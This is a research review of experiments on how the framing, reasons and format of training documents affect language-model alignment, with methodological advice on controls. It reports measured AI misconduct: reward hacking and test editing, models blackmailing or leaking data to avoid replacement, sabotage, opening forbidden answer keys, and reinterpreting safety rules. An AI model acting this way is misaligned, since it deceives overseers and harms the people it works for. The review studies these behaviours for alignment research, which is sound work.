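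The other account is that approval matters when it indicates what kind of character the assistant is. If the assistant is one of many characters that a base model can play, documents about an honest assistant that sees nothing wrong with a shortcut suggest a different character from documents about an assistant that knowingly betrays its users. Both characters take the shortcut, but only the second would be likely to falsely incriminate a colleague. The same reasoning explains why a legitimate request for insecure code prevents broad misalignment.

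Jose and Stastny's result is weaker evidence against this second account than it appears. Their sample document, a magazine-style history of how AI safety came to value the search for exploits, is about AI systems and their developers in general. The model may therefore have learned an opinion about reward hacking without connecting it to its own character.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports more encouraging results for character. Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have) and stories about admirable AI systems improved Claude's alignment, even though they had little in common with the tests. But the AI systems in such stories behave well and the writer also approves of them, so either the behaviour or the approval could explain the improvement. In a smaller test by Tice and colleagues, fiction about good AI companions had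 much less effect than documents about AI systems making the right choice in high-stakes situations. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models may have been too weak to apply a story's lesson to a different kind of situation.

Another possibility is that both kinds of document make the topic more prominent, and post-training then determines whether the model adopts or avoids the behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up the work of Tice and colleagues. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, the effects it found often disappeared after further post-training and did not extend to more realistic tests. According to a commentary on the results, documents about misaligned AI led to the same improvements as documents about aligned AI in most settings. If so, even the behaviour that the documents describe matters less after post-training.

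The first account has more support for behaviour measured soon after training on the documents, but mostly because researchers have varied the described behaviour much more often than whether the documents approve of it. Existing experiments hardly test the second account, which concerns approval of the model's own conduct.

### An experiment that would decide

An experiment to settle the question needs all four kinds of document from the first table. They would describe a behaviour that the starting model shows perhaps 20% of the time, so that training can either raise or lower the rate. Editing a failing test instead of fixing the program would be a good choice. For each of several thousand coding incidents, one model writes all four versions from the same facts. Each version states its approval or disapproval in the first sentence and again at the end, using the same words whether the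 assistant cheats or reports the failure.

A document's approval or disapproval must not change what the reader expects the assistant to do. If a document describes the developers as angry about the behaviour, a reader may assume that they will soon remove it. Every document should therefore state how often the assistant acts this way and that every version has done so. The documents should also give no reasons for the approval or disapproval, because documents that explain a model's principles, like those in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), can have an effect of their own.

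In the first copy of the four sets, the assistant has the name of the model being trained, which also appears in the test prompts. The experiment also needs a second copy of all four sets in which the assistant has the name of a different AI system. If approval affects behaviour by shaping the model's own character, then whether the documents approve or disapprove should have a larger effect in the first copy than in the second.

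The two accounts differ most clearly on misconduct that the documents never mention, such as lying to a customer. These invented rates show what each account would predict for documents about the model itself:

| Documents | Only the description matters | Approval shapes the character |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats, writer approves | 12% | 8% |
| Cheats, writer disapproves | 12% | 16% |
| Honest, writer approves | 6% | 4% |
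| Honest, writer disapproves | 6% | 8% |

Measuring test editing itself would be a poor way to choose between the accounts, because both approval and disapproval might increase it. Approval might make cheating seem acceptable, while disapproval might lead the model to take on the character of a wrongdoer, and the two effects could cancel out when the two conditions are compared.

The effect of approval is the average difference between the approving and disapproving versions across both behaviours:

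$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y_{\text{cheats, approves}} - Y_{\text{cheats, disapproves}}) + (Y_{\text{honest, approves}} - Y_{\text{honest, disapproves}})\right].$$

In the table, A is 0 under the first account and −6 points under the second. The main result is how much A differs between documents about the model and documents about the other system. If A were about −6 points for both, approval would have an effect that doesn't depend on the model's own character, and neither account would be right as it stands.

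With n runs per arm and a standard deviation of σ between runs, A has variance σ²/n, and the difference between the two values of A has variance 2σ²/n. A simple comparison of two arms has the same variance, so the seven runs per arm from the earlier examples are enough to detect a difference of 4 points. The eight arms then require 56 models, and a neutral arm with documents about software testing would add seven more.

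Before drawing conclusions from a null result, the researcher should ask the models to rate test editing. If those trained on approving documents rate it no more favourably than the others do, the models did not learn the documents' verdict, and the experiment has not tested either account. Jose and Stastny's documents would pass this check.

Each model should then go through the same reinforcement learning on tasks that reward cheating, followed by the same tests. Even if approval makes no difference at first, it might still affect what the model learns from being rewarded for cheating, which is the effect Jose and Stastny hoped for. This second stage would be much noisier. The spread of their four runs suggests a standard deviation of almost 9 points, so seven runs per arm could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more.

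## Experiments that keep the behaviour and change the reasons given for it

Several groups have tested whether language models infer broader preferences from the reasons given for a behaviour, by keeping the behaviour in the training data fixed and changing the reason. The reason for approving of a behaviour can tell a reader more than the approval does. For example, someone who prefers cream cheese to Brie because it is cheap will probably also prefer a bus to a taxi, while someone who prefers it because it is American may not care about taxis but may have firm views on trade.

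### Cheap cheese and American cheese

Li and colleagues wrote two specifications for how a model should behave. Both contain the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explains them by affordability and the other by attachment to America. For each specification, the researchers trained a copy of the base model Llama 3.1-8B on synthetic documents that discuss it. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chat transcripts, in which the assistant expresses the cheese preferences without giving reasons for them.

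In tests unrelated to cheese, the model with the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the model with the America documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues ran each arm with four seeds. Models they trained on the documents and general instructions, without the cheese transcripts, showed the values less strongly.

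The starting model and the transcripts were the same in both arms, so the difference must come from the documents. But if a document says that the assistant likes cream cheese because it values affordability, a model could learn that value directly from the document and apply it to transport without learning anything from the cheese preferences. If the reason changes what the model learns from the transcripts, the transcripts should have a larger effect after training on the documents than without it.

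Baines and colleagues tested this when they repeated the experiment on six models. They crossed the documents with the cheese transcripts and calculated the interaction, which here is the effect of the transcripts after the documents minus their effect without the documents. These are the interactions in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 (−8.3 to 0.3) | 16.0 (11.0 to 21.0) |
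| Gemma | 11.5 (6.9 to 16.2) | 4.3 (0.4 to 8.1) |
| OLMo | −0.8 (−5.6 to 3.9) | 9.2 (4.9 to 13.6) |
| Qwen | −2.5 (−6.8 to 1.8) | 2.0 (−2.9 to 6.9) |
| Mistral Nemo | 19.9 (13.9 to 26.0) | 1.0 (−3.2 to 5.2) |
| Granite | 8.4 (3.9 to 12.9) | 6.2 (1.9 to 10.6) |

Five of the twelve effects are indistinguishable from zero, and Llama and Nemo each show a large effect for one value and none for the other. If each model counts as one observation, the average effect is 5.4 points for affordability (standard error 3.9) and 6.5 for America (standard error 2.3). The reasons probably change what models learn from the transcripts, but not by much. Baines and colleagues found much stronger evidence that the documents alone shift the values.

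A positive interaction can be misleading. OLMo's is hard to describe as generalising from American cheese to American politics, because the transcripts lowered pro-American answers both in the copy trained on the America documents and in the copy without them. The interaction is positive only because the drop was larger, at over 9 points, in the copy without the documents.

The replication also has weaknesses, because Baines and colleagues had to rebuild some of the data and scoring. They trained each arm with one seed, so their intervals don't account for random variation between training runs. The original result for Llama is less sensitive to this variation because it used four seeds, but the comparison between models with and without the transcripts doesn't subtract the effect of the transcripts alone.

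Base models also already associate cream cheese with America and with low prices. Baines and colleagues' experiment on ships' crews largely avoids such associations because its charter is invented. Its two sets of documents are unusually well matched. A planning model chose each document's title, audience and summary based on a 52-word description that mentioned neither the charter nor profit. One of four writing models then wrote the document twice, once for each motive. After both trained models were given identical examples that suited either motive, the profit-trained model chose profit in 92% of conflicts, and the charter-trained model followed the charter at nearly the same rate.

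This is a cleaner version of the cheese result, but it too depends on later training. In another model, after fine-tuning on the examples, the charter-trained copy was 34 points more likely to follow the charter than a control. When Baines and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on the same task, without written reasoning, the advantage was 8 points.

### Rules, reasons and sub-rules

A developer who wants a model to follow a rule can give reasons for the rule or spell it out in more detail. Li and colleagues compared these approaches using three specifications that share five core rules. The first contains only the rules, the second adds the values and motivations behind each rule, and the third divides each rule into many sub-rules and matches the second in length. They trained two Qwen models on documents about each specification and on demonstrations with written reasoning,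 using four seeds and the same number of tokens in every arm.

In the test, the model manages a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. Both additions reduced harmful actions compared with the rules alone. Li and colleagues also measured policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action:

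| Specification | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with sub-rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

The sub-rules arm is needed to separate the benefit of reasons from the benefit of a fuller specification, because an explanation adds text and also clarifies what a rule covers. Matching the number of training tokens doesn't control for this, since documents about a short specification have to repeat the same few points more often. The sub-rules add a similar amount of detail without giving reasons. On Qwen2.5, they lowered policy misuse by 8 points, and reasons lowered it by another 10. On Qwen3, there was little misuse left to remove.

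Sub-rules are also a demanding control because they are useful guidance rather than padding. However, an explanation of why a rule matters may include an explicit statement that the rule still applies under pressure, which is close to a sub-rule against misuse. Li and colleagues also seem to have identified policy misuse by reading the models' reasoning, so a new experiment would give a stronger result if policy misuse were chosen as its main outcome beforehand.

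A later comparison found almost no benefit from giving reasons. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, which include being honest, avoiding harm and favouring America. The first constitution gives no reason for the rules. The second says the model must follow them because the constitution assigns them. The third derives the other four rules from the one about favouring America, so the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. The models learned these motivations. When they had to explain a choice, the model trained on the second constitution cited that constitution, and the model trained on the third cited outcomes for America.

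Khursheed and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules. Afterwards, the three kinds of model gave harmful answers at overlapping rates and differed little on tests of misalignment and honesty. A separate experiment on cheating in coding tasks left out the constitution without reasons. In that experiment, the models with either stated motivation still learned to cheat.

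The two results may be compatible. Li and colleagues tested their models without first rewarding them for breaking rules, which is a much easier condition. Their explanations also concern the purpose of each rule. A model that avoids harm to protect America's reputation has no reason to avoid harm that nobody will notice. Before the opposing training, the model with American reasons took harmful actions on a similar email test about as often as the original gpt-oss-20b, while the other two took them somewhat more often.

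Li and colleagues report their largest effects for another specification, about self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Documents and demonstrations together reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% on Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% on Qwen3-32B. Demonstrations with written reasoning but no documents reduced it only to 48% and 14%, respectively.

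They then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. The models trained with the documents did better at every size. On Qwen2.5, they needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations for a similar result, so 2,000 with the documents would roughly match 80,000 without them. On Qwen3, they needed about 60 times fewer if the demonstrations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer if they did. With written reasoning, Qwen3 approached zero harmful actions at the largest sizes with or without the documents, so the test could no longer measure a difference.

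These curves come from one seed. The comparison arm had no documents, so the curves show the value of all 41 million tokens about the specification, only some of which give reasons. Baines and colleagues confirmed the basic effect on Qwen2.5, where the rate of harmful actions was 6% after training on documents and demonstrations, and 44% after demonstrations alone. When they replaced 2% of the demonstrations with ones that contradicted the specification, the rates rose to 31% and 65%.

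### Good conduct with and without ethical reasoning

In *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic changed the reasoning in the demonstrations. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time, averaged across three test scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Anthropic had Claude generate similar scenarios and answers, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and fine-tuned the model on them. The rate fell only to 15%, even though the training scenarios were much like the test.

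For the other arms, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt while generating the answers and removed it before training. The most effective instruction asked the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about uncertainty and oppose deception. It also told the model to object to rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to people. The resulting answers contained more explicit reasoning about ethics.

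| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Answers filtered for conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Answers with fuller ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More answers with fuller ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

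Anthropic concludes that reasons matter more than actions. The amount of data is unlikely to explain the drop from 15% to 3%, because the two sets have about the same number of tokens. The results were also similar when the researchers cut the datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements. The answers could still differ in length, because transcripts average about 3,000 tokens and much of that is probably the scenario.

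The filter checked only that the assistant avoided the harmful option, so the two arms may also differ in what the assistant did instead. In a sample answer with fuller reasoning, the assistant refuses to falsify performance data, then plans to finish its urgent work, document the problem and object through proper channels. In a sample answer from the other arm, the assistant also gives a reason for its refusal, saying that sabotage would compromise its integrity. The arms therefore differ in how much ethical reasoning they contain, and possibly also in how well the assistant behaves.

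The instruction may also have affected the answers in ways other than the reasons they give. Gisler and colleagues showed that a model with a preference in its system prompt can pass that preference on through faithful paraphrases, and here Claude wrote the answers for another Claude model under an instruction that contained many values. The 3% figure is also the best result from several instructions compared on the same test, so it makes the chosen instruction look slightly better than it is.

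The advice dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only advises, makes the role of reasons harder to judge. In one transcript, a security engineer wants to let automated defences cut more of a power grid's capacity without human approval. Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. Claude was told to follow its constitution when writing the first answers, and another instance rewrote them using the relevant part of the constitution. When Anthropic skipped the rewrite, harmful actions rose from about 1% to 19%.

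The first drafts presumably also gave thoughtful advice with reasons, but they hardly helped. The rewrite could have improved the reasons, the advice, the tone or all three, so this result is evidence that overall quality matters. A more direct test would match length, as the length-matched arm did. One model would write two versions of every answer with the same actions, giving ethical reasons in one and equally long practical reasons, about deadlines or who needs to know, in the other.

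Good answers of any kind can share habits that a model learns along with the reasons. In June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers described adapting both approaches to Gemini 3 Flash. In one early attempt, they wrote examples in which the assistant asks for clarification when a request is vague, and the model began asking for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?". They then built a tool that uses a language model to find recurring patterns in a dataset. When they removed answers that open by validating the user's emotions, such openings fell from 26% to 20% of the model's replies, while its tendency to confirm a user's delusions hardly changed. Removing answers in the same way could show whether a habit such as listing options explains any of Anthropic's result.

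### The same claims as documents and as conversations

Anthropic also varied how the training data presented claims about Claude's character. Some sets of documents said that Anthropic wants Claude to be a certain way, others that Claude tends to be that way in practice, and others that Claude prefers to be that way. The researchers also made a chat version of each set by having Claude write a user question for each document and using the document, lightly rephrased, as the answer.

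Models trained on each set of documents did better than models trained on its chat version on tests of whether they could recall the constitution and avoid inventing parts of it. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Anthropic's explanation is that models learn facts mostly from documents during pretraining, whereas a chat in which the assistant asserts something unfamiliar might teach the model that the assistant makes things up. The document and chat versions are more closely matched than most pairs in this area because their content is nearly the same. However, they test format more than phrasing, and documents had the advantage however the claims were phrased.

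In further trials, the most effective documents either imitated ordinary web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might in a report on a country's constitution. Anthropic suggests that discussion lets the model explore the details instead of treating them as orders. These documents were also more varied, which could also have made them more effective.

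A model can learn what a constitution contains without acting on it. Anthropic's models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. In the Google DeepMind project, early models could list the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team later planned each document around a trait, an action that shows it, and why the action shows it. The team thinks this planning helped, but did not test documents without the reasons.

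Stories can give reasons through a character's thoughts. Anthropic added about 12,000 stories to its other documents, many with an inner monologue about setting boundaries or handling self-criticism. Harmful behaviour fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have worked as well. Training on the same stories without the inner monologue would show how much the reasons contribute.

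### Reactions from an unstated belief

A reason can also stay implicit, as in Wu and colleagues' training data, which consisted of reactions to everyday events. They combined 173 situations with questions such as "What went through your mind?" to make 343 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a neutral reply and one reply reflecting each of six beliefs: that one is worthless, worthy, unlovable, lovable, incapable or capable. All arms used the same prompts, and words that name a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

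After training, the ten models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, from a starting average of 16.7%, on kinds of question that the training had not covered. These included general statements about oneself, ways of coping and explanations of events.

In the three models that had a neutral arm, training on neutral replies raised the choice of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points. Training on replies written from that belief raised it by only a further 5 to 17 points. Without the neutral arm, the whole increase would have seemed to come from the belief.

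A cheerful or gloomy tone could explain part of the results, but the specific belief used in training also mattered. Of the choices that matched the trained belief's tone, 46% to 52% were for that belief. If only tone mattered, the expected share would be 33%, because there were three negative and three positive beliefs. Training on "unlovable" was an exception, because it raised "worthless" more than "unlovable".

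The shift also occurred when the belief was hard to guess from the replies. Wu and colleagues split the replies by how easily a reader could guess the belief and trained Llama-3.1-8B on each half. The harder half produced a shift of 17.4 points, compared with 21.7 for the easier half.

Copying is also unlikely to explain why the models trained on "incapable" answer "I don't know", since only 4 of their 343 training replies contain that phrase. These models picked "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as those trained on "capable", even on questions that both kinds of model answered correctly when they had to choose.

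Wu and colleagues use the word "belief" only for a pattern of responses. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) supports that caution with the finding that fine-tuning on a character can make a model play the character fluently while barely changing what the model internally treats as true. Emergent misalignment did change what the model treats as true, well beyond the subject of the training data. A model that answers "I don't know" more often may therefore be playing a self-doubting character.

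### Framing or new content

A sceptic can object that none of this is framing. "The assistant likes cream cheese because it is affordable" contains a claim about the assistant's values that "because it is American" does not, and a model that later prefers cheap transport has learned that claim. Some communication researchers make the same objection to emphasis framing. The replication by Baines and colleagues supports it, since the documents shifted the values even without the cheese transcripts. The objection applies even more to the reactions in Wu and colleagues' work, where the replies themselves differ in content.

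On the opposing view, the reason frames the behaviour even though it is new information. The transcripts show the same conduct in both arms, and the documents supply a context that changes what that conduct means, much as a stated purpose changes the meaning of insecure code. The interaction measures the framing part of the effect, and it was clearly positive in about half of the cases. According to Baines and colleagues, the work of Li and colleagues also suggests that later fine-tuning generalises better when documents explicitly link a behaviour to the value behind it.

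Both effects seem to exist, and in the cheese experiment directly teaching values has the larger and more reliable effect. The policy misuse results can't be split between the two effects, because training in every arm used both documents and demonstrations.

A more closely matched pair of document sets could test whether it matters that the preference is explained by the value. In one set, some documents would say that the assistant prefers cream cheese and others that it values affordability. In the other set, each document would join the two claims with "because". Both sets would state each claim equally often. If training on the cheese transcripts then increased the preference for cheap transport only after the joined documents, the model would have used the reason to interpret the transcripts. If the transcripts had the same effect after both sets, the explanation would have added nothing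 to the two separate claims.

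## Separating framing effects from lost capability and general drift

Fine-tuning on two datasets that differ only in framing can damage one model more than the other, and this damage is easy to mistake for a change of values. An incoherent model gives strange answers, and a judge may score some of them as hostile. A model that has forgotten some of its earlier training may stop refusing harmful requests, even if nothing in the new data encouraged harm. A model that has become worse at planning or using tools may look safer because it fails to carry out a harmful plan.

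### An arm trained on unrelated text

Drift is the change that any fine-tuning on similar text would cause. In the earlier invented example, the model misbehaved in 5% of its answers before fine-tuning, 8% after neutral documents and 12% after framed ones. If another arm, trained on the same amount of text about gardening in the same format, reached 7%, then 2 points of the 7-point rise would come from fine-tuning of any kind, 1 from the topic and 4 from the framing. Such an arm would also help interpret results like those of Brazilek and Dunn, where most of the Llama models ended up below the untrained model.

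The choice of unrelated text can affect the results, so it is better to draw the texts at random and to use more than one set. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 training steps on harmless text written by people. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning a model on harmless examples, picked because they resembled harmful ones inside the model, weakened its safety training.

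Drift can be much larger than the framing effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* measured how far the first training step would push a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards misaligned answers. Every kind of real text pushed it that way, and ordinary chat did so more than insecure code. Insecure code with an ordinary request pushed harder than the same code with an educational request, but the difference was about 7% of the push they shared. In a model this size, that difference did not carry over to the answers. After 375 steps, a judge rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers misaligned in the insecure arms and 4.5% to 8.0% in the educational arms, the reverse of the usual order.

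### The coherence threshold

Most studies of emergent misalignment have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) states the common rule that an answer is misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps nonsensical answers from being counted as misaligned. In a typical judge prompt, a coherence score of 0 means that the answer makes no sense, 50 that it is confused and rambling, and 100 that it shows a clear understanding of the question, so a cruel or false answer can still score 100 for coherence.

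However, it can also create a difference between arms. Suppose each arm gives 1,000 answers:

| Arm | Coherent answers | Misaligned and coherent | Share of coherent answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framed | 600 | 60 | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Neutral | 950 | 57 | 6.0% | 5.7% |

Among coherent answers, the misalignment rate is 4 percentage points higher in the framed arm. But the two arms gave almost the same number of clearly harmful answers, and the framed arm's rate is higher mainly because it gave more incoherent answers and fewer harmless ones. Dividing by all answers removes most of the gap, but it treats every incoherent answer as harmless. If all 400 incoherent answers in the framed arm were counted as misaligned instead, its rate would be 46%. When the arms differ this much in coherence, neither way of calculating the rate reliably measures the effect of framing.

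Studies report misalignment as a share of either coherent answers or all answers. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) repeated Betley and colleagues' training recipe on an open model and found misalignment in 6.6% of coherent answers, or 4.8% of all answers. Researchers should report both figures, along with the share of answers in each arm that were coherent.

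Other filters can bias the comparison in the same way. Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment after training on subtly wrong advice than on obviously wrong advice. But their filter counted satirical or absurd answers as incoherent, and training on obviously wrong advice produced more of those, so the filter may explain part of the difference. Dubiński and colleagues drop answers that the judge labels as refusals. If a framing makes a model refuse more often, this excludes the model's safest answers from the calculation.

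Researchers can sometimes change the test so that fewer answers drop out. Models trained on insecure code often reply to ordinary questions with code, which a judge can't easily score for alignment. One of Drake and Eberstadt's models replied in prose only 26% of the time. When they asked it to reason first, the share rose to about 90% and misalignment in coherent prose was still below 2%, so the low rate was not just a result of the missing answers.

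The alignment threshold affects the size of an effect more than its direction. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), one kind of training reduced misalignment by an average of 1.6 points when answers scoring below 20 counted as misaligned, and by 6.7 points when the threshold was 40, but over 96% of the runs showed a reduction at every threshold tried. Judges also tend to reuse a few round numbers. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so the misalignment rate depended largely on how often it gave a single one of them. Domingues and colleagues recalculate their results for 15 combinations of the two thresholds, which takes little extra work because the answers are already scored.

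### Capability tests on every arm

A model can be coherent and still have lost abilities, so every arm needs capability tests. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested four models before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on either secure or insecure code. They asked each of 228 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, ten times. None of the models showed a statistically detectable loss after fine-tuning on insecure code, although two scored about 2.3 points lower, and a sample of this size could miss a loss that small. All three versions of GPT-4o also got 300 out of 300 on a simple task of looking up numbers in a table.

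These tests did not capture every change. Costa and Vicente also had the models answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people, and measured how consistently each model repeated its answers. Consistency fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, but also by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. Without the secure-code comparison, the whole drop would have looked like an effect of the harmful data.

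The capability test should measure the skill that the misbehaviour depends on. If an experiment checks whether a model opens a forbidden file, the researcher can also ask it to open a permitted file with the same tool. A model that opens neither has probably lost the ability to use the tool. It also helps to count attempts separately from successes, since a failed attempt at sabotage is better evidence of limited skill than of good values.

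### Documents that recast failure

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, October 2026) shows why this matters. It studies functional welfare, meaning states in a model that resemble frustration or distress and vary with how well the model represents itself as doing. The paper does not claim that the model feels anything. The researchers repeatedly told Google's Gemma 3 27B that its answers were wrong, then gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. The model misbehaved 65% of the time after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies.

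Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on 15,172 synthetic documents about an invented field of research, which presented failed attempts as a normal early part of any long effort. They then gave the original model and the fine-tuned copies the same conversations, word for word, including the seven rejections. The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points, including two other kinds of training:

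| Training | Misbehaviour after rejections | Repair of reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|
| Documents recasting failure | −39.1 | −22.7 |
| Joyful character | −29.2 | −5.2 |
| Calmly narrated maths solutions, with practice at finding errors | −18.5 | +3.3 to +5.5 |

The documents reduced misbehaviour the most, but they also did the most harm to error correction. The model became much less likely to fix mistakes in reasoning it was given, and it flagged 21% of correct solutions as needing correction, compared with 10% before. This looks more like a reduced ability to tell correct from incorrect reasoning than a learned attitude that failure is normal and mistakes need no fixing.

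The narrated solutions reduced misbehaviour without this damage, so a model can behave better without losing the skill. This doesn't show how much of the 39-point drop came from the documents' message. About half of the drop also occurred after neutral conversations, which contained no failures to recast. The document arm was a single training run, and the published comparison is with the original model, not with documents that describe the same failures neutrally. Jhaveri and colleagues built a control set about a different invented field, but they do not report how it affected misbehaviour. That set also seems to claim that negative emotion does not exist, which would make it a poor neutral control.

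General tests can miss this kind of damage. Training on calm solutions without practice at finding errors lowered repair scores by 2 to 3 points but did not change accuracy on ordinary maths problems.

### Comparing arms at equal capability

If the framed arm has lost more capability than the neutral one, a researcher can save checkpoints of both models during training and compare those with the same capability score. Wang and colleagues did something similar in their reinforcement learning experiments, where later checkpoints were more misaligned but also less coherent. They used the latest checkpoint that gave incoherent answers less than 5% of the time.

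The result can depend on when the arms are compared. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that emergent misalignment from insecure code appeared late in training, after the models had learned the task, and that stopping early avoided it. If arms are compared after the same number of steps, one that learns faster could therefore look more misaligned only because it is further into overtraining.

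When the arms are matched on capability, the copy chosen from the more damaged arm will usually have had less training on its framing. If that copy doesn't misbehave, the damage may have caused the misbehaviour seen later in training, or the copy may not have seen enough framed text yet. Experiments should therefore compare the arms at equal training as well as at equal capability.

### FrameRef and the stable region

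De Lima and colleagues designed their experiment to limit general change. They wanted models that simulate people who are easily misled by one kind of framing but otherwise judge claims as before. Their dataset, FrameRef, starts from 191,817 claims that people had marked as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B restated each claim in five framings (authoritative, consensus, emotional, sensationalist and prestigious), and a reasoning model checked that each restatement still answered the same yes-or-no question. With the 881,923 restatements that passed, the dataset has 1,073,740 claims. Consensus restatements failed this check most often, at 19%. Average length ranges from 26 tokens for the consensus framing to 37 for the sensationalist framing.

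The human check gives only modest support for the framings. Each of 120 people judged 20 of the 40 claims, for a total of 2,400 judgements. All six versions of every claim were tested, but no one saw the same claim twice. Acceptance of false claims varied with the framing (p = 0.038), but acceptance of true claims did not (p = 0.23). The test treats the judgements as independent, although there were only 20 false claims and each person made many judgements, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

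De Lima and colleagues tried to make a model gullible by relabeling false claims in one framing as supported. The model then answered "supported" far too often in general, and its overall performance fell so much that they could not interpret the framing effects. It was probably easier for the model to learn to answer "supported" more often than to learn when to do so.

They then kept every label correct and weakened the training signal instead. Each example's loss is multiplied by a weight

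$$w_i = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if claim } i \text{ is false and in the target framing}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.3, a mistake on a false claim in the target framing counts for 30% as much as any other mistake. The model still trains on the truth, but training corrects it less in one place.

A pair of settings, the number of training examples n and the weight α, belongs to the stable region if

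$$|\Delta \text{BAcc}| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta \text{MSPR}_{f^*} \ge \delta.$$

BAcc is balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false claims. MSPR is the average probability the model assigns to "supported" when a claim is false, measured here in the target framing f\*. Both changes are relative to a model trained on the same number of examples with α = 1. The researcher chooses ε, the largest acceptable change in balanced accuracy, and δ, the smallest useful rise in the target error. With 15,000 examples and α = 0.3, balanced accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B changed by at most 0.015, and the target error rose by up to 0.053.

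But the definition says nothing about the other framings. These changes in MSPR, averaged over three models each, follow from the published figures:

| Target framing | Change in that framing | Average change in the other framings and the original wording |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | +0.053 | +0.052 |
| Consensus | +0.018 | +0.016 |
| Emotional | −0.019 | −0.025 |
| Prestige | +0.024 | +0.025 |
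| Sensationalist | +0.033 | +0.033 |

The models that De Lima and colleagues tested mostly became either more or less gullible in general. Responses to the target framing shifted almost exactly as much as responses to everything else, although the researchers describe the shifts as localised with some spillover.

Balanced accuracy cannot detect an equal rise in a model's acceptance of true and false claims. If a model accepts 70% of true claims and rejects 40% of false ones, its balanced accuracy is 55%. If it then accepts 5 percentage points more of each, it accepts 75% of true claims and rejects 35% of false ones, so its balanced accuracy is still 55%. The baseline was also only 53.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, so there was little accuracy to lose. A better definition would add a third condition, that the error in the other framings rises by no more than some small amount.

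De Lima and colleagues also simulated a feed of 100 claims in which accepting a claim led to similar ones. The altered models did noticeably worse than the baseline with this feedback and only slightly worse without it, which the researchers take as evidence against general change. However, a model that accepted a false claim then saw only false claims until it rejected one. Any generally gullible model would do badly under that rule, while in a random mix of claims its higher accuracy on true claims would offset its lower accuracy on false ones.

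Ordinary training also caused larger changes than the weakened loss did. Raising the number of correctly labelled examples from 15,000 to 25,000 increased Llama's MSPR from 0.515 to 0.642, a rise more than twice as large as the largest target effect. Mistral-7B moved in the opposite direction when the loss was weaker, so the researchers left it out of the simulation. Its probabilities are hard to interpret, though, because after 100,000 examples its MSPR was only 0.046, yet it still labelled about three-quarters of false claims as supported.

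### A new persona or the loss of safety training

Researchers also disagree about whether drift explains emergent misalignment. Some think bad examples strengthen a harmful character that the model could already play, while others think the examples gradually weaken the effects of safety training.

Giordani argued that training on insecure code erodes alignment, based on a comparison of three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the assistant made from it, and the assistant after further training on insecure code. The insecure version assigned a harmful answer about killing dangerous people roughly the same probability as the base model did, and a much higher probability than the assistant did. Giordani also used the average difference in internal activity between the assistant and the base model as the direction of alignment. In the deeper layers, the insecure version had moved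 back along this direction towards the base model. But the comparison did not include an assistant fine-tuned on harmless data, which might have moved back just as far.

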